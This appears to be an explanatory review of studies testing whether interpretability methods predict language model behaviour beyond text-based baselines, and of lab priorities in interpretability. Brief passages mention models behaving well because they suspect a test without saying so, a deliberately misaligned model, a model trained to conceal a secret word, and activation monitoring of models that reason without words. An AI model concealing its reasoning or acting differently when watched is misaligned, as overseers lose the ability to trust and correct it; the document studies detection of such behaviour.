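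The test covers only causes that a prompt edit can expose, and anyone with access to the model can try such an edit. Researchers need tools more when no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested and didn't mention it. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for these harder cases, but it is weak evidence, because a tool has more to add when the text leaves out the cause.

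We also don't know how well any judge could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

The same paper includes an experiment that doesn't depend on the tools. If a model can use its own internal states, it should be better than an outsider at learning to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model learned to predict the other about as well as the other learned to predict itself. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower task, where the edit always removed a hint about the answer. The advantage may therefore be real but fragile, or it may need more training data to appear across varied tasks.

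### Proposing a hypothesis and choosing one

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers need these tools even to propose hypotheses for testing in other ways, which is a common defence of using them. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. The table shows in how many of the ten attempts the published explanation came first or in the top three.

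| Behaviour | Published explanation | Opus 4.1: first | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Training data with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Giving the right answer after a calculator returned a wrong one | The model had worked it out itself | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model planned the rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
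| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | The model had memorised the wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The researchers chose models trained before the case studies came out. That precaution is weaker for the couplet, because Anthropic had already reported rhyme planning in March 2025, and Opus 4.5 may have been trained on text about it. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers and could have given unintended hints. But the explanations are not very surprising, and a good guesser could plausibly have thought of them.

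The findings still do more than redescribe behaviour. If the right explanation is usually among the first three guesses, there are usually two others to rule out. The Anthropic researchers who first studied rhymes, for example, expected the model to improvise until they looked inside it. Coltheart's challenge was also about choosing between psychologists' existing theories. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always find an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, most of the value of internal evidence has to come from helping researchers choose between those guesses.

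### Predicting answers to altered questions

Internal evidence did better in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, both on familiar questions and on altered ones that were harder for it.

One task was to determine whether an item's price fell between two limits. A simple algorithm compares the price with each limit and combines the results. Huang and colleagues started from an existing account of which of the model's activations hold the intermediate results. For each new question, they copied those activations into the model's runs on other questions and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm implies. If they usually did, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the new question was correct.

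Researchers compared the swapping method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones. On familiar questions, a probe at the last token of the prompt scored an AUROC of 0.955, better than the swapping method's 0.907. When the researchers changed how prices were written, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and confidence scored 0.631. The better of two versions of the swapping method still scored 0.856. The probe seems to have learned to use information in the activations that the model didn't rely on to answer.

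The swapping method was the best predictor in eight of ten altered versions of five tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it had no clear advantage over confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions have little in common except multiple-choice answers, so no detailed account of the steps was available.

This is good evidence that at least some accounts of internals are more than redescriptions of behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that the better an account did on swaps, the better it usually predicted correctness, but this no longer held once the swaps worked almost perfectly. Some activations in early layers passed the swap test but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two accounts do equally well on swaps, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts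 correctness better.

But Huang and colleagues made an easier comparison than the August 2026 test did, because they did not include an AI judge that read the question and the answer. Such a judge could have determined whether the answer was right by comparing the price with the limits. The study showed that internals can provide information beyond the model's own confidence, but not beyond what an observer could work out from the text.

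### Two rules that fit the same training data

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses a design closer to Coltheart's terms. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The networks could learn a counting rule, which accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones, or a nesting rule, which also requires every bracket to close properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so accuracy on such strings could not show which rule a network had learned. The two rules give different answers for new strings such as "())(", which has two of each bracket but in the wrong order.

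Read from left to right, that string has more closing brackets than opening ones at its third bracket, which never happens in a properly nested string. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, treated such places differently from the rest. No single-layer network had one. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68 percent of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

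The heads do not always predict better than simpler evidence. When Li and colleagues predicted the rule for held-out networks, the heads gave an AUROC of 0.85, but the training settings alone (such as the number of layers) gave 0.95. The heads predicted better for combinations of settings that the researchers had left out entirely, where they gave 0.73 and the settings gave 0.54 (guessing gives 0.5).

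A second task, turning statements into questions, avoided this problem because its 79 networks shared the same settings and differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", one rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") and the other moves the main auxiliary ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). Heads that attended to the main verb in familiar sentences predicted use of the second rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

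Some of these signs were not causes. In the bracket task, one kind of head had the opposite effect to what its name in the theory suggests. When Li and colleagues flattened the networks' attention, networks with that kind of head followed the nesting rule more often. In the question task, removing the heads hardly changed anything. A head can therefore be good evidence about which rule a network has learned even if the network doesn't use the head to apply it. We know how far to trust the sign because the researchers could check it in many networks, much as Poldrack used a database of scans to find out how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language processing.

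In this case, testing a few new strings would have settled the question faster. Examining the heads added information to the behaviour already observed, but further behavioural tests could have provided the same information. If two theories predict different behaviour on a new input, researchers can usually test that input directly. They need internal evidence only when they can't, or when the theories predict the same behaviour on every input but propose different steps for producing it.

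It is uncertain whether such predictions will work for harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announced a contest to predict from a model's internals whether its correct answer to an olympiad mathematics problem would survive changes to the problem. In early trials on one model, a simple probe was right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A method based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time. Both methods' results varied considerably between samples.

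### Why the results differ

| Study | What researchers predicted | What they compared internals with | Did they intervene? | Did internals help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether a prompt edit changes behaviour | An AI judge reading the conversation | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | The model's confidence and ordinary probes | Yes | Usually, on altered questions |
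| Li and colleagues | Which rule a network follows on new inputs | Training settings | No | Yes, for unfamiliar settings |

Different baselines probably explain much of the difference. Only Karvonen and colleagues compared internals with a capable reader who had all the relevant text. The other two studies also used narrow tasks, where researchers knew beforehand what to look for, whereas a judge given an arbitrary conversation had to decide which activations mattered and what they meant.

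Another reason comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an investigator to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators using the group's autoencoder did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Activation oracles have also helped recover a secret word from a model trained to conceal it. One successful strategy was to read the activations where the model's reply begins and look for concepts that had not appeared in the conversation.

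Karvonen and colleagues think this strategy works because narrow training leaves conspicuous signs in the activations that don't appear in the text. When Gemma misread the function, by contrast, the cause was in the prompt but was hard to recognise as the cause. This explanation fits the results well, and it suggests that reading activations helps most when the text doesn't contain the relevant information, and least when the text contains it among many other possible causes.

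### What the laboratories now expect

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

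The Anthropic team still expects a model's internals to reveal things that its behaviour does not. Lindsey writes that newer models do more reasoning without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Researchers who read only a model's outputs may therefore catch fewer problems, so the team wants to monitor activations directly. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including in real cybersecurity incidents.

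These plans show what practitioners think is worth trying, which is only indirect evidence that it will work. A monitor has to predict bad behaviour, so it could use a signal that plays no part in causing it, like some of the heads in the bracket networks, whereas an investigator has to choose between explanations. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on "what contextual factors drove its decisions", which is close to the question that reading activations did not help to answer in August. But investigators can also change the prompt and run the model again, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did to check their own case studies.
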